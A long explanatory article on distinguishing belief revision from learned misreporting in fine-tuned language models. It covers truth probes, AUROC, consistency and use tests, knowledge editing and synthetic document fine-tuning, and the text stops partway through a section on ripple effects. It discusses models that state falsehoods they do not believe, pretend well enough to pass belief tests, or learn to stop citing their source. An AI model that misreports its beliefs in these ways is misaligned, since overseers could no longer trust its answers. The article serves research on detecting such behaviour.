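# How to tell whether a trained model changed its belief or learned to misreport it

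## What separates a changed belief from a learned false report?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text in two phases. In pre-training, it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text. After each round of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further, using a smaller, more carefully chosen body of material. This material may be example answers to copy, or scores. To produce scores, the model writes several answers to the same question, and people or other models grade them. Training then makes answers like the best-graded ones more likely.

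Training passes graders' mistakes on to the model. Suppose the people who score a model's cooking answers believe that cakes bake at 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F, which the model learned in pre-training. The graders repeatedly mark 450°F as correct, which makes it a *grader-endorsed falsehood*, and by the end of fine-tuning the model answers 450°F to every training question about cake temperature.

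Training may have replaced the old belief, so that the model now treats 450°F as the temperature at which cakes bake. This is *belief revision*. Training may instead have changed only the model's answers to such questions and left the old belief in place, which is *learned misreporting*. Both kinds of model answer the training questions identically, so those questions cannot distinguish them. A model with a revised belief also uses the wrong temperature in other tasks, such as writing recipes or oven software, and appealing to its honesty will not recover the correct one. A misreporting model still holds the correct temperature, and a good enough method might extract it.

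Under the operational definition used here, a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as true across contexts, reasons and acts from it, and represents it as it represents other claims it treats as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, use "belief" similarly, as shorthand for a set of measurements, without claiming that models literally hold beliefs. Misreporting does not imply an intent to deceive. *Telling FIBS* (2026) likewise defines a "knowing falsehood" as a statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose.

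*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an earlier version of this problem. It imagines an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", answers from the system's own model of the situation. Another, the "human simulator", predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. As long as the human labels are right, the two behave identically on the training set. When people mislabel a case, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake while the translator is penalised for its correct answer.

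The argument that grader-endorsed falsehoods should push models towards misreporting assumes that the system's picture of the world stays fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter the weights that picture depends on, and a model that has come to share the graders' error fits the data just as well without having to simulate them. Which outcome training produces is therefore an empirical question, and the answer can depend on how the data present the falsehood. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues taught Qwen3.6-27B false versions of 12 news events, each in two ways. One dataset came from an instruction to answer according to the false outcome and never acknowledge that it was false. The other came from a description of a world in which the outcome had happened, including its consequences. The researchers removed the instructions before training. Models trained on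 either dataset asserted the falsehood, but by an internal measure, more of the old belief survived in those trained on the instructed version.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) considers a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model may have come to believe this sincerely. It may still believe otherwise, in which case it is lying by the paper's definition, which requires only a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Or it may have learned the answer as a conditioned reflex, with no internal sense of asserting anything false. Both the lie and the reflex count as learned misreporting if the old belief is still present. They may differ internally, though, because a reflex need not involve the old belief, and a test that looks for signs of known falsehood as the model answers could miss it.

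Asking the model plainly does not settle the question either. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing what a model asserts when the prompt gives it a reason to lie with its answers to three neutral questions about the same proposition. If the neutral answers disagree, the benchmark counts the model as having no belief. This method works when the pressure to lie comes from the prompt, because a tester can remove it. Pressure from fine-tuning is in the weights, so it affects the answers to neutral questions too.

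### Activations, truth probes and AUROC

Since a changed belief and a learned false report can produce the same answers, researchers also look inside the model. A model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a chain of layers. Each layer modifies the vector and mixes in information from earlier tokens. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Information flows only forward, so in "The earth is round" only the vector at "round" has received information from every word. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann explain in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that this last vector is therefore a sensible place to look for any judgement the model computes about the sentence.

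A truth probe is a separate, simple classifier that tries to read the judgement off. To build one, researchers write a list of statements whose truth nobody disputes, some true and some false. They run each statement through the model, record the activation at its last token in a chosen layer, and fit the classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone. The probe never receives the text. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

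p(x) = σ(w · x)

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights and σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function. The simplest choice of w, the "mass-mean" probe, is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Logistic regression instead uses the weights that best predict the labels. Either way, w gives a direction in activation space, called the *truth direction*. A statement scores as more true the farther its activation lies along this direction.

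A common measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Ten true and ten false statements make a hundred pairs; if the true statement gets the higher score in 85 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score false statements above true ones. If statements about cake temperatures keep their real-world labels, and the probe does track belief, belief revision should push its AUROC on those statements towards 0, while misreporting should leave it high. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, it would not change if fine-tuning raised every score by the same amount, although a fixed cut-off between "true" and "false" would start to misclassify statements.

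The weak point of this test is the assumption that the probe tracks belief. A probe learns to predict labels, and many properties coincide with truth on any list of undisputed statements. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* lists several, including being true and commonly believed, true and easy to verify online, or true and socially acceptable to assert. After fine-tuning on graded answers, the probe may instead track whether a grader would accept the statement. A grader would accept "Paris is in France", which is true, but the grader used in fine-tuning may also accept "cakes bake at 450°F", which is false. A probe that had learned to detect grader approval would then score the false statement as true, even in a model that only misreports its belief.

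### Other routes to the same answers

A model that answers 450°F may have changed its belief or learned to misreport it, but it may also be playing a role. Language models adopt characters easily. One playing Darwin in 1882, for example, denies knowing about DNA. Sturgeon and colleagues compared false claims that a historical figure would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with equally false claims on matching topics that the same figure would have rejected. This comparison distinguishes a model that takes on a character's beliefs from one that becomes more accepting of false claims in general. They found that prompting a model to play a character, or fine-tuning it on in-character answers, changed what it asserted but had little effect on how it represented truth.

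Even a model's own name can refer to a role it plays. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training Qwen3-32B on documents of the form "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". The model then acted to a moderate degree as though X were true when X was harmless, and much less when acting on X would hurt the user. Playing a role resembles misreporting because the model keeps its old belief, but it is harder to detect because a model that plays a role well also reasons and acts in character.

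A model may also hold both answers and give one or the other depending on the context. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, built such a model on purpose. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its own fact in a special tag, and then put facts that were not in the training data into the tag. On simple questions, the share of responses that acted on the fact without citing the tag as its source rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.86 after training on ten thousand facts. The same weights yield different answers when the tag contains a different fact or none, so a single verdict on what this model believes about a given topic would be misleading. Training can also create such dependence by accident. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that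 knowledge learned from an edited passage can depend on the text that preceded it in training, so that the model fails to recall it when that text is missing.

Training can change a belief only partially. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an independent set of probe experiments, trained two small Llama 3 models on 40,000 documents full of false baking advice. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's estimate for the target claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but its average estimate for 20 related claims, which should become likelier if the advice were true, fell by 0.02. A model in this state has neither kept its old belief intact nor fully acquired a new one. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the change did spread, with the estimate rising by 0.53 for the target claim and 0.27 for the related claims.

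Finally, training may have damaged the model's knowledge in general. In the same experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model began with average probe scores of 0.90 for plainly true statements and 0.02 for plainly false ones, a gap of 0.88. Training on the cake documents narrowed the gap to 0.78, and training on documents claiming that arithmetic varies from place to place narrowed it to 0.67. Training on ordinary assistant conversations and travel-booking dialogues did not change it. But training on correct mathematics problems narrowed it to 0.75, so a change of subject can narrow the gap about as much as false content does.

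Standard benchmarks may miss such damage. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various entities were real or fictional. Models fine-tuned on documents about a single false fact got worse at telling the two apart, although their scores on three capability benchmarks stayed within noise of the original model's. A wrong answer about cakes from such a model could result from this broader damage, so any test of one claim needs comparison claims that training did not target.

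### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for counting an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. The requirements apply mainly to internal representations, because Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model, but the behavioural tests draw on the same ideas.

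*Accuracy* requires that a probe's readings be mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. If a representation were mostly wrong about such questions and the model still performed well, something other than belief would have to explain the performance. Herrmann and Levinstein treat true beliefs as a starting point for investigating false ones. Researchers first establish that the method works where the answers are known, then use it to find errors. For the cake model, the accuracy standard therefore applies to statements that fine-tuning did not touch, and the comparison of activations with answers depends on it. Accuracy is not enough by itself. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a test set of common facts, the accuracy of earlier probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

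*Coherence* requires beliefs to fit together. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should reject the claim that they do not, and rewording a claim without changing its meaning should leave the belief unchanged. A method that measures belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and". The test of consistency across wordings and contexts draws on this standard. A tester can apply it without knowing the right answer, but many things besides the model's own beliefs are coherent. What most Westerners believe may form a consistent enough set of claims, and so may the opinions of a well-drawn character.

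*Uniformity* requires the same representation, read in the same way, across subjects. It partly justifies fitting a probe on statements about cities and then applying it to statements about cakes. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require it partly for convenience, since a model might track truth differently in different subjects, in a way that no single probe could read. They also cite weak evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark, who had found different truth directions for positive and negated statements about the same cities. The comparison between activations and answers depends on uniformity more than any other test does.

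*Use* requires that the model rely on the representation when it produces output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model advises taking an umbrella in the rain rather than a newspaper. If pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend the newspaper, the model was relying at least partly on that representation. The test of whether a model reasons and acts from a claim draws on this standard but examines behavior, checking whether the claim shows up in the model's work. The difficulty is that beliefs produce actions only in combination with goals. A system that aims to deceive also benefits from true beliefs, but acts on them quite differently than an honest one does.

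None of the four standards closely matches the remaining test, survival under challenge. The closest match is a short discussion of stability over time. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that some beliefs should perhaps persist within a conversation when new information arrives, but they leave the question open. They hesitate to require any stability across training, when the weights are changing. On their account, a model may count as believing 350°F before fine-tuning and 450°F afterwards, provided each belief meets the standards at its own time.

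### The cake example and its test bed

The cake claim comes from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) try to measure how deeply a model believes an *implanted fact*, a false claim that researchers train or prompt it to hold. They test whether the model applies the claim in related tasks, maintains it under scrutiny and argument, and represents it the way it represents genuine knowledge.

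Their main experiments use Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, and 24 false facts in four classes of plausibility. Nine are "egregious" and contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Five are "subtle" technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Another five concern invented events from before the end of the model's training data, including a golfer's refusal to join a rival tour in 2022. The last five concern events after that point, so the model has not already learned a true account that contradicts them.

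The cake fact, which belongs to the egregious class, combines several claims about professional bakers: they preheat the oven to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add a quarter cup of vanilla extract to the batter, along with olive oil, vinegar and boiling water. Each fact has a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true, with background and consequences. The model that judges many of the answers compares them with the full description, so its verdict on the cake fact can depend on the butter as well as the temperature.

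Slocum and colleagues implant each fact in three ways. For prompting, they had another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, write 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. To edit weights directly, they used AlphaEdit, a method that finds the layer where a fact seems to be stored and changes that layer so that the subject leads to a new object, here 450°F instead of 350°F, while trying to preserve other knowledge. They first split each universe context into single sentences because AlphaEdit takes only short claims.

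The third method is *synthetic document fine-tuning*. A model writes many varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that treat the false fact as true. The researchers then train the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a marker at the start of each synthetic document but do not train the model to predict the marker. Without the marker and the web pages, the trained model tends to bring up cakes unprompted.

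To test the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F, the researchers ask the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about temperature safety in commercial bakeries, or roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on oven temperature because hotter ovens wear out faster. They also challenge the claim, either by telling the model that it has just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Their basic probe is a logistic regression on activations from layer 35, fitted on 200 true and false statements about topics such as whether a given entity is a company or a plant. They count the probe's result as evidence of an implanted belief only when it scores the 450°F answer as true and the 350°F answer as false.

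This evidence may not fully apply to the opening problem, in which graders approve a wrong temperature. Synthetic document fine-tuning involves no grading. It trains the model on documents designed to change its beliefs by describing a whole world in which the falsehood makes sense, and graders' approval provides no such context.

The predictions below are for pure cases of each outcome. If training has spread a misreport widely, or the model plays a role thoroughly, the results of the first three tests can look like belief revision. A probe that tracks the wrong property can have the same effect on the fourth.

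| Test | Belief revision | Learned misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency across wordings and contexts | The model answers 450°F however and wherever the question comes up | 450°F in questions like the training ones, 350°F in some unfamiliar formats or settings |
| Use in reasoning and action | The oven code preheats to 450°F, and the budget allows for hotter ovens | The model states 450°F when asked, but its code and estimates assume 350°F |
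| Survival under challenge | The model defends 450°F about as firmly as comparable things it knows | The model returns to 350°F under argument or an appeal to answer honestly |
| Agreement between activations and answers | A truth probe scores 450°F as true and 350°F as false | The probe still scores 350°F as true while the model answers 450°F |

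## Does the model give the same answer across wordings, formats and contexts?

Suppose fine-tuning rewarded a model for saying that cakes bake at 450°F, but only on short English questions from home cooks. If someone asks in Korean, or asks the model to correct a pupil's recipe, a misreporting model may answer 350°F, while a model whose belief has changed has no other temperature to give. The consistency test relies on this difference. Testers make the question gradually less like the training data and record where the model stops giving the trained answer.

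### Running the test on the cake claim

The tester first writes many versions of the question. Some are translations or paraphrases, such as "How hot should the oven be for a sponge?" Others are negations, such as "Is it a mistake to bake a cake at 450°F?", which catch a model that agrees with whatever a question proposes. The tester also changes the format, turning the open question into a multiple-choice item or a passage in which the model must find an error. The tester then repeats these prompts under several system prompts, which may tell the model that it is a different assistant or a cookery teacher. Training can also tie errors to a named user, so the tester should vary who the prompt says is speaking.

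A model's output is partly random, so the tester samples each prompt several times. Repeated samples show how much the answers to one prompt vary, but the tester still needs several wordings, because a flaw in the wording of a question can affect every answer to it. A grader, usually another model, sorts the answers into 450°F, 350°F and anything else.

The share of 450°F answers means little without two comparisons. The first is with the same model before fine-tuning, because some formats produce the trained answer even without training. In early experiments with synthetic document fine-tuning, when multiple-choice questions left out the true answer, unmodified models picked even egregiously false claims about half the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The second comparison is with ordinary facts that fine-tuning did not touch, because some formats make a model less consistent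 about everything.

The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. In the last row, the model counts as agreeing with a claim if it leaves the claim unmarked and marks a different error that the tester planted in the passage.

| Type of question | Fine-tuned model agrees with 450°F | Original model agrees with 450°F | Rise, in points | Fine-tuned model agrees with known baking facts |
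|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worded like the training data | 96% | 2% | 94 | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 90% | 2% | 88 | 93% |
| Korean translation | 84% | 3% | 81 | 88% |
| Choice of 350°F or 450°F | 78% | 10% | 68 | 85% |
| Find the error in a passage | 40% | 15% | 25 | 80% |

The rise shrinks by 69 points between the first row and the last, from 94 to 25. Agreement with known facts falls by 17 points over the same rows, so the difficulty of the format accounts for roughly that much and leaves about 52 points unexplained. In Korean, the rise shrinks by 13 points and agreement with known facts falls by 9, which leaves only about 4 points unexplained. Subtracting percentages like this is crude, especially near 0% or 100%, but it prevents the tester from mistaking a hard format for a hidden belief.

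Models often fail to state things they know. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a short prefix that, when placed before a question, helps the model retrieve facts. They used the same prefix for many questions, so it could not just contain the answers. On three unedited models, it raised the average share of facts recalled by 53.9% relative to asking plainly. Small changes in context can also affect a model's answers. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) changed only the position of a cue in a conversation, and the rate at which Qwen 3.5 4B adopted a false answer changed by 27.3 percentage points.

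### Does a narrow report lapse?

Some evidence suggests that the effects of training fade with distance from the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations, then asked them direct political questions and broader questions about their worldview. The ideological shift was weaker on questions further in meaning from the training conversations, though it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. The result suggests that the effect of training on a model's reports should weaken gradually instead of stopping at a sharp boundary, although political leanings are not factual beliefs.

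An experiment by Slocum and colleagues comes closer to learned misreporting. They trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt listed false claims, labeled them as false, and included an instruction to pretend they were true. When they removed the system prompt, the model no longer made the false claims, so it had learned to make them only when told to pretend.

That result depended on keeping the instruction in the training data. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models without the instruction, the models kept asserting the falsehoods. Training on falsehoods that a grader endorses resembles this second case, because nothing in the prompts marks the answers as pretence. If the training questions also vary widely, the model may misreport in every context and so pass the consistency test while still holding its old belief.

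Changing the model's supposed identity can reveal differences in its answers that paraphrasing the questions misses. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tested its model on claims that Qwen3 supposedly gets wrong. It used 16 questions per claim, eight about what Qwen3 believes and eight about the claim itself, and sampled four answers to each. It repeated this under five conditions: a short and a long system prompt telling the model that it was Qwen, one telling it that it was Claude, one asking it to role-play Qwen, and no system prompt. For an obscure claim about lipoic acid, the model asserted the falsehood more often under the prompts that mentioned Qwen, and most often when asked to role-play.

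One exception to this pattern was the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, for which the model gave the false answer as often under the Claude prompt as under the Qwen prompts. This is a well-known misconception that probably appeared in the model's pre-training data. The format also mattered. Under the Qwen prompts, false answers reached a given level within 500 training steps when the model answered immediately, but took more than 3,000 steps to reach the same level when it reasoned in writing first.

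### Paraphrases, multiple choice and other languages

Most measurements of consistency come from experiments that edit a model's weights directly. Like synthetic document fine-tuning, these edits involve no grader, so the results are only indirect evidence about grader-endorsed falsehoods. But the experiments do show how far a change in one kind of answer can spread to others.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited Llama 3 8B to replace 1,000 of its own answers with the correct ones. They then asked the model to write each answer and, separately, to answer a multiple-choice question with the old and new answers as options. They tried three editing methods: AlphaEdit; RLEdit, which learns how to make edits by reinforcement learning; and UltraEdit, a lightweight method for making many edits in succession.

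| Model | New answer, in writing | New answer, to a paraphrase | New answer, in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 16.3% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 67.8% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 64.8% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 49.2% | 37.3% |

The edits made by all three methods carried over fairly well to paraphrases. RLEdit raised the share of new answers by 54 points when the model wrote out its answer, but by only 8 in multiple choice. Gu and colleagues call this "surface compliance" and conclude that the model imitates the new answer without changing its belief. The figures for AlphaEdit suggest that the gap isn't just due to multiple choice being too hard for an edited model. Still, the edit may have left the model unsure, so its failure to choose the new answer doesn't show that it firmly believes the old one.

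The same experiment also shows why the unedited model's rate matters. Placing irrelevant passages before the multiple-choice question cut RLEdit's share of new answers from 41.9% to 21.9%, but it also cut the unedited model's share from 33.7% to 17.6%. Most of the drop therefore had nothing to do with the edit. Without the unedited model's results, the edit would seem to lapse when the context changes.

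Edits made in one language often fail to carry over to others. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in English in Llama 3.1 8B and counted how often the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. With the editing method AlphaEdit, on a standard set of invented facts, it did so for 97% of the edits when tested in English and 90% in German, but for only 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu.

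In Verma and colleagues' explanation, an edit made in English ties the new answer to the activation that the English question produces. A question in Hindi produces a different activation, so the edit has little effect on it. By their measure, German questions received at most about 40% of the English signal, and Hindi and Urdu questions less than 8%. A model edited this way may therefore answer differently in Hindi without misreporting, because the edit hardly changed its Hindi answers.

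In *CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026), which compares Chinese and English edits, a single model could hold a different new answer to the same question in each language. With an editing method called MEMIT, English edits to Llama 3 8B succeeded on 75% of the original English questions but only 39% of paraphrases. The same edits scored 44% in Chinese, but much of that may be a floor created by the scoring, which credits matching tokens, rather than transfer between languages. Another editing method, PMET, scored 43% in Chinese after English edits, although it reached only 20% in English. The paper's main results don't include a score for the unedited model, which would settle the question.

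Facts implanted by synthetic document fine-tuning carry over to other languages much better. Slocum and colleagues trained models on English documents only, then asked their open questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The models gave the implanted answers about as often as in English. But models that had only been given the false fact in a system prompt did the same, and they often gave up the claim when challenged. Agreement across languages is therefore weak evidence of belief, because a model can repeat a claim in another language without believing it.

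### The inverse-cube model

In the sharpest inconsistency in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to critique a text that stated it. They had trained the model on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the pull between them to an eighth. Under the real inverse square law, the pull falls to a quarter.

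A tester who gave this model only physics problems would conclude that its belief had changed, and one who gave it only texts to critique would conclude that it had not.

A request to find what is false implies that something is, so the model might reject the cube law because the request calls for a rejection. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kind of request had much less effect on plausible implanted facts. For example, one model was trained to believe that Kansas voters had passed an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, which they in fact rejected. It quibbled about a detail of the resulting ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed. A useful control for the gravity model would be a text stating the true law. If the model also called that false, its rejection of the cube law would be weak evidence about its beliefs.

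Other formats produced a similar split. Models gave the implanted answer at similar rates on open questions and when choosing between the true and false answers. But when they received full descriptions of both the real and the invented world, they seldom chose the invented one if the fact was egregious. The longer descriptions may have brought out more of what the models already knew.

### A replication that pretending could pass

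An independent replication of synthetic document fine-tuning found a more serious weakness in tests of this kind. The researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct for three passes over 10,000 documents claiming that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content. In fact, the sugar helps preserve it. The researcher then measured belief with four tests of 50 questions each: multiple choice with the true answer left out, multiple choice with it included, open questions, and questions that asked the model to reason about both the true and false claims before choosing one.

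The training worked about as well as in the original experiments. The trained model scored between 0.48 and 0.78, compared with the researcher's rough estimate of 0.45 to 0.80 from the original results. The untrained model scored close to zero on almost everything.

Next, the researcher tried to get the same scores from the untrained model by prompting. Stating the false fact in the system prompt did poorly, except when the true answer was not an option. When the prompt also included ten examples of answers that went along with blatant falsehoods, such as the Pacific being smaller than Lake Superior, the untrained model beat the fine-tuned model on all four tests. When instructed to pretend the false fact was true, it scored 100% on all four.

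A model told to pretend has no reason to change its belief, yet its answers were more consistent than those of the model trained on documents. The researcher considers the objection that the tests were meant only for models that haven't been told to pretend. This is a fair defence of the tests for an ordinary model, but a weaker one for a fine-tuned model, because training may have taught it to pretend, and the tester can't undo that training by deleting a line from the prompt.

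Slocum and colleagues also found that a pretending model did well on open and multiple-choice questions, but its scores fell when they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. In the replication, the pretending model's scores stayed near 100% even after a warning that it had been fine-tuned on something false. The two experiments worded the pretence differently, so the results may differ because one prompt kept the model in its role more firmly than the other.

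The researcher then looked for questions on which pretending would conflict with another of the model's goals. A second model was trained on documents claiming that bleach is an effective sports drink, and the test questions came from users who were clearly about to drink it undiluted. The fine-tuned model and all the prompted ones scored low. The training had probably failed to implant the claim, since the fine-tuned model's scores on open questions were already very low, though the result could also mean that the model was only playing along.

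### What a pass and a failure each establish

If a model passes this test, its report doesn't depend on the wording of the training questions. With a few extra prompts, the test can also rule out a simple reflex. When Slocum and colleagues surrounded their questions with up to ten distracting clauses, models trained on synthetic documents gave the implanted answer as often as before. A reflex triggered by a keyword might have produced that answer less often.

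Passing this test is much weaker evidence of how far the claim has spread into the model's other knowledge. Training on 40,000 paraphrases of one description produced about the same scores on direct questions as training on 40,000 varied documents. The varied documents led to much higher scores only on tests of whether the model applied the claim.

Passing these tests also doesn't show that the old answer is gone. Baser and colleagues studied edits that succeeded for 85% to 97% of facts, depending on the model and method. They then trained a prefix on 1,000 edited facts to make each edited model prefer its original answers, and tested it on 1,000 others. Without changing the weights, the prefix restored the original model's top answer in 80% of cases on average. A version made of ordinary text did so in 49%. The prefix had not been trained on the answers it recovered, so they must still have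 been available in the edited models. This does not establish that the models were still using those answers in normal operation.

When a model fails to give the answer it was trained to give, the useful evidence is what it says instead. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes a model that researchers had edited to answer "Philadelphia" where it used to answer "Paris". When further fine-tuning erased the edit, the model didn't return to "Paris" but answered "London", a more common city name than "Philadelphia". Similarly, if the cake model says 400°F in Korean, it has learned 450°F only weakly in that language, but that answer isn't evidence that it has been hiding 350°F.

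A return to 350°F is more informative, provided that the model stays consistent about known facts in the same format. It means the old temperature is still in the weights and some contexts bring it out. The model may be misreporting in the other contexts, or retrieving different temperatures in different contexts, as the edited models did in Chinese and English.

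## Does the model use the claim when it reasons and acts?

A model can memorise "450°F" as the answer to a family of questions without changing its other answers about baking. But oven temperature also affects how long a cake needs, how much gas a bakery burns and which gloves its staff should wear. No training set lists all these consequences, so a model whose answers about them fit 450°F is probably working them out from the claim. Researchers therefore treat using a claim as stronger evidence of belief than repeating it. A trained answer that the model doesn't use may be a misreport, or a shallow memory unconnected to the rest of its knowledge.

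### Three tests of use

Slocum and colleagues use three kinds of test. Practical tasks, like the smart-oven code, come with tools and realistic requirements. Causal questions, like the one about bakery safety, are about a direct consequence of the fact but don't mention the fact itself. Fermi estimates, like the maintenance budget, are back-of-the-envelope calculations several steps removed from the fact.

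Slocum and colleagues also implanted the fact that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios, a phenomenon supposedly discovered in 2018 by a fictional Dr Elena Marconi. In the practical task, the model has to repair a trading algorithm that predicts price movements badly. In the transcripts, the model trained on synthetic documents builds the phenomenon into its code and cites Marconi's research. The model edited with AlphaEdit also mentions Fibonacci levels, but only as an ordinary tool that real traders use, so Slocum and colleagues count it as not using the implanted fact.

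The difference between those two answers is subtle, and a judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, has to detect it thousands of times. The judge reads descriptions of the true and false worlds, the question and the answer, and decides which world the answer fits. For practical tasks, it is instructed to discount anything the model could have inferred from the task's wording. This matters in the trading task, which mentions that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain levels.

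The researchers drop any answer the judge finds ambiguous. The reported rate is therefore the share of unambiguous answers that fit the false fact, and it depends heavily on what counts as ambiguous. For causal questions, the judge normally counts an answer that never mentions the false fact as agreeing with the truth. For Fermi estimates, it treats such an answer as ambiguous, and it counts an answer as agreeing with the truth only if the answer states a true detail, such as 350°F.

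In a made-up example, 20 of 100 answers rely on 450°F, 5 rely on 350°F and 75 mention no temperature. Under the rule for causal questions, the model uses the false fact 20% of the time. Under the rule for estimates, the researchers drop the 75 answers that mention no temperature, so the rate is 20 out of 25, or 80%. A tester should therefore report how many answers the judge dropped and be wary of comparing rates between the two tests.

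The judge also looks for details of the false world in a model's working, but doesn't check whether they changed the final number. In one transcript, the models estimate the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The document-trained model estimates $66 million. A model given the Fibonacci fact in its system prompt cites it as a reason for interest in such programmes, but estimates only $23 million. The edited model never mentions the fact and gives almost the same estimate, $23.4 million. One answer from each model isn't enough to establish a pattern. A stricter test for the cake claim would sample many maintenance budgets from the model and from a matched control trained on the true temperature, then compare the amounts.

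### Prompted models use the claim too

On all three tests, models trained on synthetic documents usually used the implanted fact when they reasoned and acted, while edited models mostly didn't. The implanted fact sometimes affected answers to distantly related questions. A model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

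In practical tasks, how often the document-trained models used a fact depended heavily on its plausibility. They used most facts at high rates, but not egregious ones such as the cake claim. Slocum and colleagues could partly predict this before training from the probability the original model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. That probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their measures. For events that happened after its training data ended, the original model often already favored the false version, because the real events were surprising. A high score on one of those facts shows little about the effect of training unless the tester subtracts the original model's score.

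Prompting worked about as well as training on documents at getting a model to use a false fact. A model that had only read the fact in its system prompt also used it in practical tasks, causal answers and estimates. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the prompted and document-trained models gave almost the same answer, and both cited the same fictional hedge fund and its 23% gain in accuracy. But the prompted models often dropped such claims when challenged, so using a claim is not enough to show that a model believes it.

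One explanation is that a model can reason from a text in its prompt without accepting it. Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of this by repeating the three tests on Qwen3-8B and checking whether its answers cited the prompt as their source. When the ordinary model went along with a false fact in its prompt, its answer almost always cited the prompt. Once they excluded those answers, the model scored near zero on every test.

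The researchers then tested the model they had trained on documents about thousands of facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a tag. When the tag contained a new false fact, the model often used it as its own knowledge. In one answer, it invented supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as outdated. On causal questions and estimates, its results were close to those of models trained on documents about that single fact, except for events after its original training data ended. In practical tasks, it still cited the prompt much more often than those models did.

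Counting citations helps identify a model that is openly following its prompt, but training can remove the citations. When Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source, it also cited the prompt less on new questions. They point out that this makes the score harder to trust, since the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the tag. Counting citations is also little help with a grader-endorsed falsehood, because a model that learned 450°F from graded answers has no prompt to cite, whether or not it believes the claim.

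### Ripple effects

Researchers who edit models' weights were asking a narrower version of this question before synthetic document fine-tuning became common. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, describe a model's knowledge as a set of triples (e, r, o), each made up of an entity, a relation and an object, such as (Rome, country, Italy). An edit δ replaces one object with another:

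δ: (e, r, o) → (e, r, o′)

The ripple effect R(δ) is the set of other triples that the model must add, change or delete to describe the world after the edit. The edit's severity is the size of this set. Moving Rome to France is a severe edit because it also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling has a smaller, more local effect.

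The RippleEdits benchmark has six kinds of test. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editing method of the same name, reports results for three methods on 100 edits to well-known entities. The example questions below do not come from the benchmark.

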